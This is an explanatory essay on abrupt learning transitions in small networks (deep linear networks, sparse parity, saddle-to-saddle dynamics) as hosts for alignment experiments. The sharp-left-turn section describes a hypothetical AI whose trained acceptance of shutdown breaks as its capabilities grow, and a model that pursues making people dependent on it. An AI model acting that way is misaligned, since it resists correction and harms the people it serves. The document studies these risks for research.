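# Sudden learning in small networks: sparse parity, matrix completion and deep linear networks as settings for alignment experiments

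## Sudden jumps in training and why alignment researchers want to study them in small networks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training measures the formula's errors with a single number, the loss, and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the list of slopes showing how strongly the loss responds to each weight. Performance often improves gradually because each correction is small, but some networks show almost no improvement for most of their training and then learn their task within a short span. This happens even in networks small enough for researchers to examine and explain.

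Three small cases are especially useful for studying sudden learning. In sparse parity, a network must predict the product of a few unknown entries in a string of random plus and minus ones. In matrix completion, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) fills in the hidden entries of a table of numbers whose rows and columns follow a simple pattern. Deep linear networks only multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, so they have little practical use but are easy to analyse mathematically. Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to act as people intend, care about sudden learning because a system that gains abilities abruptly might at the same moment lose the good behaviour that earlier training had given it.

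### A jump in a network with three weights

The smallest deep linear network with a sharp jump has three weights. It multiplies its input by each of them in turn, and its task is to return the input unchanged, so the product of the weights has to reach 1. Suppose the input is 1, the loss is half the squared error, every weight starts at 0.01, and gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.1. The loss starts at 0.500 and is still 0.499 after 900 steps and 0.493 after 950, but by step 1,010 it is below 0.001.

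A jump is a fall like this one, which takes a small share of training time and follows a long stretch of little change, called the plateau. The plateau occurs here because the push on each weight is the product of the other two weights and the remaining error, and the product of two small weights is tiny. The weights still grow during the plateau. They have doubled by step 500 and grown almost tenfold by step 900, while the loss has changed by a fifth of one percent.

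Steady change like this, which leads to the jump but does not show in the loss or accuracy, is called hidden progress. A progress measure is a number that tracks hidden progress, computed from the weights or activations (the intermediate values inside the network). In this example, one divided by a weight is a progress measure. It starts at 100 and drops by about 0.1 per step, so anyone who watched it for the first hundred steps could forecast a jump near step 1,000, which they could not do from the loss read to three decimals.

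In online training, the network trains on fresh examples at every step, so it has no chance to memorise them, and its loss on the training data matches its loss on new data. A network trained repeatedly on the same finite set of examples can score perfectly on that set and still fail on new ones.

### The sharp left turn

The alignment worry is called the "sharp left turn", and its standard statement is *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argued that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Soares expects that some AI system will at some point start to work well far outside its training conditions, and will master fields such as physics and bioengineering without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He expects its good behaviour to prove shallow and not carry over. He compares this to human evolution.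 Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes by giving them hunger and sexual desire. Once humans could reason about genetic fitness, they still did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares illustrates the point with an imaginary company whose training seems to go very well. Its AI follows objectives given in plain English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. When its abilities then increase rapidly, its training to accept shutdown stops working, although its training not to fool itself about the world still works.

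Soares argues that a system can become competent without becoming aligned because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, since a simple logical structure underlies them all. Training on these tasks therefore makes systems more competent. But that competence can serve many goals, and no similarly strong pressure directs it towards what the developers want. Staying in operation also helps with almost any goal, so a more capable system has a reason to override a trained habit of accepting shutdown. The argument doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself; Soares has in mind the sort of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

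*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates the threat model into several claims. The core claim about capabilities is that they will generalise to many domains without tuning for each. Two optional claims, which would make this more dangerous, are that it happens in all domains at the same time and that it happens in a discrete transition rather than continuously. Another is that alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition, for instance because the new abilities come from a mechanism that those techniques never affected. The last is that people will be unable to intervene, either because they notice too late or because they cannot fix the problem in time.

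Krakovna and colleagues also suggest how an abrupt transition might happen. A system could be improving at many skills while one missing skill limits them all. Once the system gains that skill, the others become useful together. Their example is situational awareness, the system's understanding of its own place in the world and of how its developers train and deploy it.

Researchers cannot test most of this in a small network, because it has no range of domains to generalise across and no overseers to outpace. But a small network can undergo a discrete transition, so researchers can use it to test a narrow version of the claim about alignment techniques. They would teach the network a rule (a trained constraint) before or alongside the main task, let the network go through its jump, and check whether the rule still holds. The network and task used in such an experiment are together called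 the host network.

### Doubts about the sharpness

One line of criticism holds that capability gains will be gradual. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) disputes the analogy with human evolution. Evolution was an outer process that built a much faster inner one, learning within a single lifetime. Pope argues that evolution put billions of times more optimisation into the inner learners than into the outer process, but deleted each learner shortly afterwards. Human capabilities rose sharply once people began to pass substantial knowledge to their successors. AI developers already use most of their computing power to train one large model, so they have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover.

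Soares anticipated this kind of objection and replied briefly in the 2022 essay that, in the one real case available, capabilities did rise sharply when humans arrived, even on simple measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. This describes the history fairly but doesn't answer Pope's point about the cause. A better reply is that humans did more than pass on knowledge. They also judged which ideas made sense and kept building on the good ones, and an AI that acquired this ability could move far beyond its training even if developers didn't change how they use their computing power.

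Whether a jump appears can also depend on what is measured. In September 2022 a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, re-examined seven tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On each task, scores began to rise sharply at a certain model size, but the log-likelihood of the correct answer, a measure of how much probability the model gives to it, rose smoothly. The post concluded that developers might be able to foresee dangerous tendencies such as power-seeking if they tracked the probability of the behaviour before it appeared. A later clarification limited this claim to predicting whether such a tendency would emerge, not when.

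*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned the observation into a general critique. If a model must get ten symbols right to answer correctly, raising its accuracy on each symbol from 50% to 80% to 95% raises its chance of a correct answer from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The scoring rule makes steady improvement look like a leap. Testing too few models can have the same effect. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) plotted many more models on four supposedly emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from weaker models alone.

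This critique reduces the worry less than it first seems to, for two reasons. First, most of the evidence for it compares finished models of different sizes, whereas a jump happens within one training run. Second, the critique applies to harsh scoring rules, but in the network with three weights the loss itself, which is continuous, falls suddenly. The same happens in sparse parity. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the critique and still reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, which it takes as evidence of real reorganisation inside the model.

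It is less clear whether jumps can be predicted. Commenters on the 2022 post pointed out that tasks which never take off might have equally smooth underlying curves, in which case smoothness could not be used to predict where a jump will occur. In one published comparison, the log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect answers rose together and separated only in models trained with more than about 10²² arithmetic operations. More specific methods do better. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) trained models further on varying fractions of the data for a task and extrapolated from the results, which located the point of emergence on four benchmarks to within 0.1 nats (the unit of the pretraining loss). But someone has to know which task to test. When an ability comes as a surprise, it is probably because nobody knew what to measure, which is a good argument for studying cases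 where the right quantity is already known.

### Doubts about alignment falling behind

The other main objection is that alignment would not lag even if progress were rapid. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) observes that reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, are often small additions to the main network yet work well. Judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good loses little by assuming it is bad, while uncertainty about how to achieve an outcome is much harder to handle. Millidge sees the same pattern in people, since young children know what they want long before they can bring it about, and adults rarely fail because they mistook a bad situation for a good one. Millidge concedes that a powerful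 system might find and exploit errors in a weaker reward model if it optimised directly against that model.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, gives the most developed reply. Suppose a model learns the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. A calculation will eventually fail, and a capable model will find and correct the error. Now suppose that flawed training data leave a model with the goal of being kind mixed with the goal of making people dependent on it. The model may well notice the second goal, but it will judge that goal by the values it already has, and there is no failed calculation or other outside signal to push it back towards what its trainers meant.

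I think this dispute is partly about two different things.

Millidge gives evidence about whether a model can recognise what people value, but Soares is arguing about whether those values steer what the model does. Soares says that a language model's skill at moral questions is not much evidence either way. On the narrower question of whether a learned rule persists as a model's abilities grow, both sides rely on analogy and general experience, and neither offers a measurement taken across a jump.

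In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, Adam Jermyn (2022) proposed putting weak models in settings that encourage alignment failure and studying left turns there. The results would not settle what happens in a far more capable system, but they could show whether sudden learning itself damages what a model learned in earlier training.

### Grokking and induction heads

Grokking is the most familiar candidate for such an experiment. It is a jump in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its finite training set. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers that learned tables of modular arithmetic, the kind of addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues later worked out what one such network computes. It turns the numbers into sines and cosines and adds them as rotations, and this mechanism forms gradually while test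 accuracy is still poor. So grokking has a well-understood progress measure. The trouble is that it needs a finite training set, since with fresh examples at every step there is nothing to memorise and no delay between fitting the training data and succeeding on new data. The jump is therefore mixed up with the replacement of a memorised solution. If a trained constraint vanished, it might have been stored with the memorised answers and have gone when they went, which is a different finding from a constraint that fails because a new ability arrived. (Sparse parity can also show grokking, but it does not need it in order to jump.)

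Induction heads are an example closer to real language models. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another, and an induction head uses this to continue a pattern that appeared earlier. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the head raises the odds of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. This takes two steps: a head in an earlier layer marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head then finds a word whose mark matches the current word and copies it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly, early in training, and that the model's ability to learn from its context improves at the same time. One drawback for experiments is that induction heads need a model that reads sequences. They also compete with other circuits that can predict the same words, such as memorised word pairs.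 In a full language model, their formation makes only a small bump in the overall loss while many other things are changing, so if a constraint broke at that moment, there would be several possible causes.

### Five requirements for a host network

These drawbacks suggest what to look for instead. A good host network would meet five requirements.

1. Researchers can predict or set the time of the jump. They need to have the constraint in place beforehand and to take measurements on both sides. In the network with three weights, halving the starting weights to 0.005 moves the jump from about step 1,000 to about step 2,000. Where theory gives no such control, forecasts may do: *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents forecasts for individual training runs, made in advance and with calibrated intervals.

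2. It has a progress measure. Without one, a constraint that wears away slowly during the plateau looks much the same as one that breaks at the jump, because the loss is flat throughout the plateau. The two would call for different remedies.

3. It leaves room for a trained constraint. The network must be able to learn the task equally well with the rule or without it. If obeying the rule raises the loss, gradient descent will remove it for that reason alone. If the rule depends on weights that the task never touches, it will survive, and its survival will mean very little.

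4. Runs are cheap to repeat. Networks that start from different random weights can end up in different places, so a single surviving constraint proves little. Researchers need many runs, at several sizes and with constraints of different strengths, before they can say how often a constraint survives.

5. A control run can learn the same task without a jump. Further training can destroy earlier lessons with no sudden gain in ability at all. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that harmless supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, could erase a behaviour that researchers had installed while the model's capabilities stayed intact. Only a comparison with gradual learning can separate damage from the jump from ordinary forgetting. Such a control is easy to name and harder to build well. Starting the three weights at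 0.5 removes the plateau, for example, but it also changes how far the weights have to travel, and that difference could affect a constraint too.

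## Exact solutions for deep linear networks

A deep linear network with two layers maps an input x to W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are its weight matrices. It is trained to output Mx for every input x, where M is a fixed target matrix. A single matrix could compute any function that the two layers can, but the second layer changes the course of training in a way simple enough to solve exactly.

We will use a small target M as an example throughout. It takes two numbers and returns two, and each output is twice the corresponding input plus the other input. The input (1, 0) should therefore give (2, 1).

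### Splitting the target into modes

The singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece consists of an input direction, an output direction and a positive number called the singular value. The piece takes the part of the input along its input direction, multiplies it by the singular value, and sends the result out along its output direction. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

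The example target has two pieces, one for the sum of the inputs and one for their difference. It multiplies equal inputs by 3, so (1, 1) becomes (3, 3), and opposite inputs by 1, so (1, −1) stays the same. The singular values are therefore 3 and 1.

Each piece is a mode, and its strength w is how much of it the network has learned. Training is complete when every mode's strength has reached its singular value s.

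### Why a linear network learns nonlinearly

The output of a deep linear network is linear in its input but nonlinear in its weights, because the weights multiply one another. Gradient descent updates the weights, so the nonlinearity affects how the network learns.

In a network with one layer, if the loss for a mode is half the squared error, ½(s − w)², gradient descent with very small steps gives dw/dt = s − w. The error shrinks by the same fraction in every unit of time. Starting from near zero, every mode reaches half its final strength at t ≈ 0.69, whatever its singular value. The loss falls fastest at the beginning, so there is no plateau.

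Now let w be the product of two weights, a and b. The push on a is b(s − ab) and the push on b is a(s − ab). As in the network with three weights, the pushes are almost zero when the weights are tiny, and as either weight grows, the push on the other gets stronger.

### The equation and its solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that under four assumptions a whole two-layer network behaves like a collection of such pairs, one for each mode.

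The inputs must be whitened, meaning that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The average loss then depends only on the gap between M and W₂W₁. The weights must also be geometrically aligned with the target, meaning that the network already separates its input along the same directions as M, keeps the modes apart in its hidden layer, and sends each one out along the correct output direction. The weights must be balanced, with both layers contributing equally to each mode, so that a = b. Finally, the weights must start small, with every mode far below its singular value.

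Without the alignment assumption, the equations contain terms through which weights for the same mode strengthen one another, and competitive terms that push weights for different modes towards perpendicular directions. If the directions are perpendicular from the start, the competitive terms are zero and stay zero, so each mode evolves independently.

The rest takes a few lines. The strength of a mode is w = ab, so the product rule gives

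dw/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − ab).

The difference a² − b² never changes during training, because the pushes on the two weights add equal amounts to a² and b². Weights that start balanced therefore remain balanced, and a² and b² both equal w. This leaves

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w.

The factor (s − w) is the remaining error, which also appears in the one-layer equation. The new factor is w itself, which makes learning slow when the network has learned little. Dividing both sides by w(s − w) and integrating shows that ln(w/(s − w)) rises at the constant rate 2s. Solving for w gives the logistic curve

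w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where w₀ is the starting strength. The curve hugs zero, rises steeply and levels off at s.

### A worked example

If both modes of the example target start at strength w₀ = 0.001, a mode with final strength s reaches half that strength at t = ln(s/w₀ − 1)/(2s). This gives t ≈ 1.33 for the mode with s = 3 and t ≈ 3.45 for the mode with s = 1. Here t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the two modes would reach half their final strength near steps 133 and 345.

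The loss is half the sum of the squared errors of the modes. It begins at ½(3² + 1²) = 5 and is still 4.94 at t = 0.5. It falls to 0.52 by t = 1.7, when the network has learned most of the sum mode and almost none of the difference mode. At that point, its output for the input (1, 0) is close to (1.5, 1.5), while the correct output is (2, 1). The network then learns the difference mode, and the loss is below 0.001 by t = 5.

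If the starting strength is a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001, the modes reach half strength at t ≈ 2.49 and t ≈ 6.91, which is roughly twice as long as before. The rises are no slower, because going from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes ln(81)/(2s) units of time, which doesn't depend on the starting strength. This is 0.73 for the sum mode and 2.20 for the difference mode.

A smaller starting strength also separates the steps more cleanly. With a starting strength of 0.001, the difference mode is already at 6% when the sum mode reaches 99%. By then the loss has fallen to 0.44 without settling at 0.5, so the curve has a shoulder instead of a flat middle plateau. With a starting strength of 0.000001, the difference mode is below 0.1% at the same stage, and the loss stays above 0.47 until t = 5.

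During the plateau, each mode grows exponentially at the rate 2s, so the strength of the sum mode doubles every 0.12 units of time while the loss barely moves. The logarithm of w therefore rises linearly, which makes it an easy measure of this hidden progress. A researcher can calculate the growth rate from two measurements of log w, then use that rate to work out the mode's final strength and the time of its jump. Measuring w requires the mode's input and output directions, which anyone who chose the target knows.

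The plateaus also have a geometric explanation. When both of a mode's weights are exactly zero, their gradients are zero too. Each mode can therefore stop changing either at zero or when complete, which gives the example four stationary points. Only the one with both modes complete is a minimum. The other three are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. Training starts near the saddle point with both modes at zero, moves close to the one with only the sum mode complete, and then reaches the minimum. This is called saddle-to-saddle learning. In these networks, every stationary point other than a global minimum is a saddle point, so gradient descent never has to cross a barrier. This is less certain in nonlinear networks.

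### Starting from random weights

The solution assumes that the network starts out aligned with its target, which no ordinary network does, so Saxe and colleagues checked it against simulations that started from small random weights. Their task had 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree of categories. The modes corresponded to distinctions at different levels of the tree. The logistic curves matched the simulated ones reasonably well, with some delay from competition between modes. A nonlinear network with a tanh hidden layer also followed them closely, although Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this probably depends on the task.

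*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) explains why random starts work. It studies networks in which one layer starts at zero and the other is a small random matrix, so the weights are neither aligned nor balanced, and proves that learning then has two phases. In the first, the directions inside the network turn towards those of the target while the strengths and the loss stay where they were. The length of this phase does not depend on how small the starting weights are. In the second phase the modes rise, strongest first, and the wait for a mode with singular value s is about ln(1/ρ)/(2s), where ρ measures the size of the starting weights. The logistic solution gives the same wait to leading order.

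When the initial weights are random, two kinds of progress therefore go unseen during the plateau. The directions turn and settle before the strengths have grown large enough to notice, so a researcher who tracked only the strengths would miss the turning.

Martin and colleagues also describe a case in which the loss does not fall in separate steps. Their theory covers very large networks that must learn a number of modes proportional to their size. When the target's singular values fill a continuous range, the steps merge and the loss declines smoothly after the initial plateau. Separate jumps require a target with a few well-spaced singular values.

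The assumption of whitened inputs is harder to drop. Saxe and colleagues extended their solution to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, but only when those directions match the input directions of the target's modes. Otherwise, the equations for the modes no longer separate.

### What more layers change

For a network with L layers, the same derivation gives

dw/dt = L(s − w)w^(2 − 2/L).

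With L = 2 this is the equation above, and with L = 3 and s = 1 it describes the three-weight network from the previous section. Adding a third layer raises the exponent on w from 1 to 4/3, which makes a large difference when w is tiny. The table gives the results for the example target in the same units of time.

| Layers | Starting strength | Half strength, s = 3 | Half strength, s = 1 | 10–90% rise, s = 3 | 10–90% rise, s = 1 |
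|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 0.73 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 0.73 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.14 | 9.15 | 0.46 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 33.1 | 99.1 | 0.46 | 2.01 |

With two layers, the length of the plateau depends on the logarithm of the starting weights, so even a large reduction in them adds only a modest delay. With three layers, the length is inversely proportional to the starting weights, which is why halving them doubled the plateau in the three-weight network. With four layers, halving them roughly quadruples the plateau, while the length of the rise hardly changes. In deeper networks, the rise therefore takes up a much smaller share of training.

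Depth also makes it easier to learn similar modes one at a time. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) defined two modes as learned in separate phases if the stronger is nearly complete before the weaker has changed much. They bounded the largest starting strength that allows this. As the singular values get closer together, the required starting strength shrinks exponentially for two layers but only polynomially for three or more.

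Suppose the singular values are 1.1 and 1, and the stronger mode must reach 90% before the weaker one passes 10%. Under the bounds from Gissin and colleagues, a two-layer network needs a starting strength below about 10⁻¹⁰, while for three layers the threshold lies somewhere between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. They derived these bounds for a simplified model in which each mode is a single weight raised to the power of the depth, then proved that matrices follow the same equations if every layer starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix.

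Very deep networks can still train quickly. Saxe and colleagues found that if the learning rate is adjusted for depth, the number of training steps needed approaches a finite limit as layers are added. They confirmed this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, with networks of up to 100 layers of units. A smaller starting strength, which produces a longer plateau, also increases the delay relative to a shallow network.

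### What a different optimiser changes

These results concern gradient descent, and the staircase can disappear under other training methods. Muon, an optimiser used to train some large language models, adjusts each update to have about the same size in every direction it contains. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon on deep linear networks. Under this version, all modes grow together at the same speed, so those with small singular values finish first. Training avoids the saddle points, and the loss has no staircase.

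With unit-size updates and a starting strength of 0.001, both modes in the worked example would follow the same curve until the difference mode finished at t ≈ 0.97. The sum mode would finish at t ≈ 1.70.

Changing the optimiser is an imperfect control for an experiment on jumps. The network, the data and the starting weights can all stay the same, but what the network learns can change. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through one shared layer, and showed it only some of the pairings. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the network found a solution that also worked on the unseen pairings. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings equally well but failed on the others, apparently because it had memorised each training pairing separately. If a trained constraint survived under one optimiser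 and not the other, the jump would be only one possible reason.

### Learning several components at once

A 2022 post on the Alignment Forum derives the same S-shaped curve less formally. It starts from the premise that some tasks depend on several components being right at the same time. An attention head, for example, is of little use unless all of its matrices are close to correct. While most components are wrong, improving any one of them barely helps, so the gradient is weak. As some of them improve, the gradient on the rest gets stronger.

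The simplest case in the post is a target matrix of rank one, which means that it has a single mode. The target is the outer product of two vectors, a and b: each entry is an entry of a times an entry of b. The model is the outer product of two learned vectors, x and y, and gradient descent moves x according to

dx/dt = a(b·y) − x|y|².

The first term pulls x towards a, in proportion to how well y already matches b, and the second shrinks x. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to any given target, so b·y is close to zero at first and the second term dominates. The loss falls a little as the components of x and y perpendicular to a and b decay, stays flat while the components along a and b grow from almost nothing, then drops once those components are large. The early fall is absent from the worked example only because the weights there start small and already aligned.

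The post then varied the rank of the target, using vectors with 100 entries. The loss had a clear plateau at low rank but declined gradually at rank 100, where the target uses every available direction. The proposed explanation is that with many vectors, some always start near a useful direction, and they finish at different times. This agrees with the merging of steps that Martin and colleagues derived. However, the plateau returned at full rank when the network was trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales each weight's update separately, and the derivation does not account for that.

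Readers of the post discussed whether it explains grokking. One commenter who had studied grokking broadly agreed that the post described much of what happened in the sudden transitions in their own work. Another pointed to a detail that fits less well. In the toy model, the match between a learned vector and the target sometimes rises, dips and rises again, possibly because two vectors grow towards the same target and one has to reverse. Networks that learn modular addition show similar bumps, but at every frequency they use, and it isn't obvious what would be competing there.

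The derivation is best read as explaining why the parts of a solution come together suddenly. It does not explain the delay in grokking, because the toy model cannot memorise.

### Noise as a progress measure

Everything so far assumes that the network follows the exact average gradient. In practice, stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step contains noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) works out how this noise affects each mode.

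They treat training as a continuous process with random disturbances. If the weights are balanced and aligned, the modes still evolve independently, and the strength of each one follows

dw = [L(s − w)w^(2 − 2/L) + c(w)]dt + √D(w) dB.

The first term is the equation for L layers from above. The second, c(w), is a small drift that the noise itself causes. The last is a random disturbance, where dB stands for the increments of a standard random walk and D(w) sets their size. When the training answers contain no errors,

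D(w) = 2(η/b)L²(s − w)²w^(4 − 4/L),

where η is the learning rate and b is now the number of examples in a batch.

The noise along a mode is therefore tiny when the network has learned almost none of it, because w is near zero, and vanishes once the network has fully learned it, because s − w is zero. Since the noise always peaks before the network has fully learned the mode, Corlouer and colleagues conclude that it carries information about learning.

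Their formula puts the noise peak at exactly half of the final strength for two layers, at 60% for four, and never beyond two thirds at any depth. In the two-layer example, the noise along the sum mode would peak at t ≈ 1.33, in the middle of the jump. A researcher waiting for the peak would learn that a jump was under way and would soon end, but would get no warning before it started. The noise also grows during the plateau, but so does the mode's strength w, and computing either requires knowing the mode's directions. In a deep linear network, the noise is therefore a worse progress measure than w. It could be more useful in networks whose modes nobody knows in advance, and Corlouer and colleagues propose studying nonlinear networks next.

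Errors in the training answers can also hide the signal. The formula has no peak before a mode is complete if the errors' standard deviation is more than half of the mode's singular value in a two-layer network, or more than about 37% of it in a four-layer one. As the errors grow, modes with small singular values therefore lose their peak first.

The experiments broadly support the theory. Most used networks whose layers were 12 × 12 matrices, a target with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, and one fresh example per step. In a four-layer network, the measured noise along each mode rose and fell as the formula predicts, peaking while the network learned that mode. A six-layer network with five modes learned them from strongest to weakest under both ordinary and stochastic gradient descent, and the loss fell in steps. The noise changed the length of the plateaus but not their order, and usually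 slowed learning.

The timing agreed less well. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous equations took about 30. The equations assume vanishingly small steps, which real training doesn't take. If an experiment depends on predicting when a jump will come, full-batch gradient descent or a few calibration runs would be safer than relying on these equations with a batch size of one.

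Corlouer and colleagues also tested cases where the assumptions fail. Networks that started from ordinary random weights never became as balanced as networks that started balanced. Their imbalance shrank relative to the size of the weights, but mainly because the weights grew. The noise still followed the predicted pattern, even when the hidden layers were twice as wide as the input. Its peak height was roughly proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, as in the formula.

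The weights stayed aligned for most of training. The researchers measured how much the network mixed the input direction of one mode with the output direction of another, which should be zero if the weights are aligned. Most of these cross terms stayed small, but a few rose briefly while the network was learning a mode, and the largest connected the two strongest modes. The exact solution omits this interaction, which simplifies the equations but is a problem for any test of whether learning one mode can damage a constraint stored in another.

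## Proofs about saddle-to-saddle learning in other networks

The logistic solution gives the time of every jump in a deep linear network, but only when the network starts aligned with its target. For ordinary random weights, the proofs cover less of training. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) studies gradient descent with very small steps, starting from random weights multiplied by a factor α, as α shrinks to zero. Jacot, Ged and colleagues conjecture there that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout. At the first saddle, the network outputs zero for every input. At the second, its weight matrices have rank one, and the rank rises with each further saddle until the network fits the data. Training would then amount to a greedy search that fits a network with one unit in each hidden layer, then one with two, and so on, stopping at the first width that works.

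Jacot and colleagues proved the first step. If one mode of the target is stronger than all the others, the network leaves the first saddle along the path a network with one unit per layer would follow, which brings it arbitrarily close to the second saddle. This happens with probability 1 in networks with two or three layers, but for deeper networks the proof guarantees a probability of only one half, because training might get stuck near the start. The time to escape grows as α shrinks, at the same rate as in the exact solution.

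Two obstacles have prevented a proof of the remaining steps. First, gradient descent fails to escape a saddle if it arrives from certain rare directions. Random starting weights almost never lie in those directions, but training determines the path to the second saddle, and nobody has proved that this path avoids them. Second, in networks with more than two layers, the loss is flat to second order in every direction around the first saddle but curves upwards in some directions around the second, which complicates the analysis.

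The simulations fit the whole conjecture. A four-layer linear network with 100 units per hidden layer, trained to fill in the hidden entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, went through three plateaus. But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that finding a proof for the entire course of training, especially in deeper networks, is an open problem.

### Every jump in a diagonal network

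Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, give a complete proof for a simpler network. A diagonal linear network computes a weighted sum of its inputs in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. They derive every saddle that training visits and the time of every jump between them, in the limit of tiny starting weights and for almost any data.

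Their method tracks a running total, for each coefficient, of the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that coefficient since training began, with time measured in units of ln(1/α). Each total starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1. A coefficient can be positive only while its total is at 1 and negative only while its total is at −1, and is otherwise zero. During a plateau the coefficients are constant, so the gradients are too, and the totals change at constant rates. When a total reaches 1 or −1, the network jumps to the coefficients that minimise the loss under these sign rules.

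The running totals are therefore a good progress measure, because they change linearly over time while the loss is flat, and anyone who knows the data can calculate when the next one will reach its limit.

Pesme and Flammarion's worked example has two coefficients, which move from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and then to (−0.2, 2). The first coefficient returns to zero at the second jump and takes the opposite sign at the third. It cannot go straight from 0.2 to −0.2 because it must stay at zero while its total moves from 1 to −1. So a jump can erase something the network learned in an earlier one. In this example the data require the change, so a trained constraint stored in such a coefficient would disappear even if learning were gradual.

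*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the result to more general two-layer diagonal networks and to deeper ones with generic starting directions. It attributes the behaviour to invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that training cannot leave once it is inside.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give the broadest account of staged learning so far in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, and invariant manifolds are also central to it. They consider any layer that sums the contributions of interchangeable units. A unit can be a hidden neuron, an attention head, or a convolutional kernel (a small filter that a network slides across an image). They proved the first two of the three steps in their argument.

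The first step shows where the saddles come from. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until its gradient is zero, without fitting the data. If we add a second unit that copies the first and split the original output weight between them, the wider network computes the same function. The gradient on each of its weights is equal or proportional to a gradient in the narrow network, so it is also zero. In many architectures, adding a unit whose weights are all zero has the same result. Every point where a narrow network's gradient is zero therefore has a corresponding zero-gradient point in every wider network.

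The wider network could use its extra unit to lower the loss further, so the point where the narrower network stops is usually a saddle for the wider one. This is always true in deep linear networks and holds under mild conditions in others. In the example target with singular values 3 and 1, a network with one hidden unit can learn only the sum mode, which leaves a loss of 0.5. In a wider network, the same solution is the saddle that causes the second plateau.

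The second step connects the saddles. If two units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In many networks, a unit with zero weights stays at zero. In networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, two units with proportional weights stay proportional. In linear networks, any linear dependence between units persists. Each of these relationships defines an invariant manifold on which a wide network behaves like a narrower one. If a small change to the weights breaks exactly one relationship at a saddle, the network gains one effective unit and moves along the new manifold until it reaches another stopping point.

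Simplicity here means having few effective units. At each jump, a linear network gains rank, a ReLU network gains kinks (points where its output bends), a convolutional network gains kernels, and a self-attention model gains heads.

The third step is to explain why ordinary training would follow these paths, since random weights do not break exactly one relationship. Zhang and colleagues call their arguments for this step heuristic. They proved results about simplified equations that approximate training while the weights are small, and only for two-layer networks. They then argued that real training stays close enough to the manifold to reach the next saddle, and that the same process repeats there.

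### Two causes of staged learning

Training stays near a manifold if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found two ways for this to happen.

In a linear network, the separation is between directions. Near zero, the weights grow exponentially along each of the target's modes, at a rate equal to its singular value. If the weights start at around size ε, when they reach ordinary size along the strongest mode they are only around ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) along the next one. For singular values s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1 and a starting size of 0.001, this is about 0.01. By then, all the units have turned towards the same direction, so the network has rank one. The data determine the gap between the growth rates, and every unit takes part in every jump.

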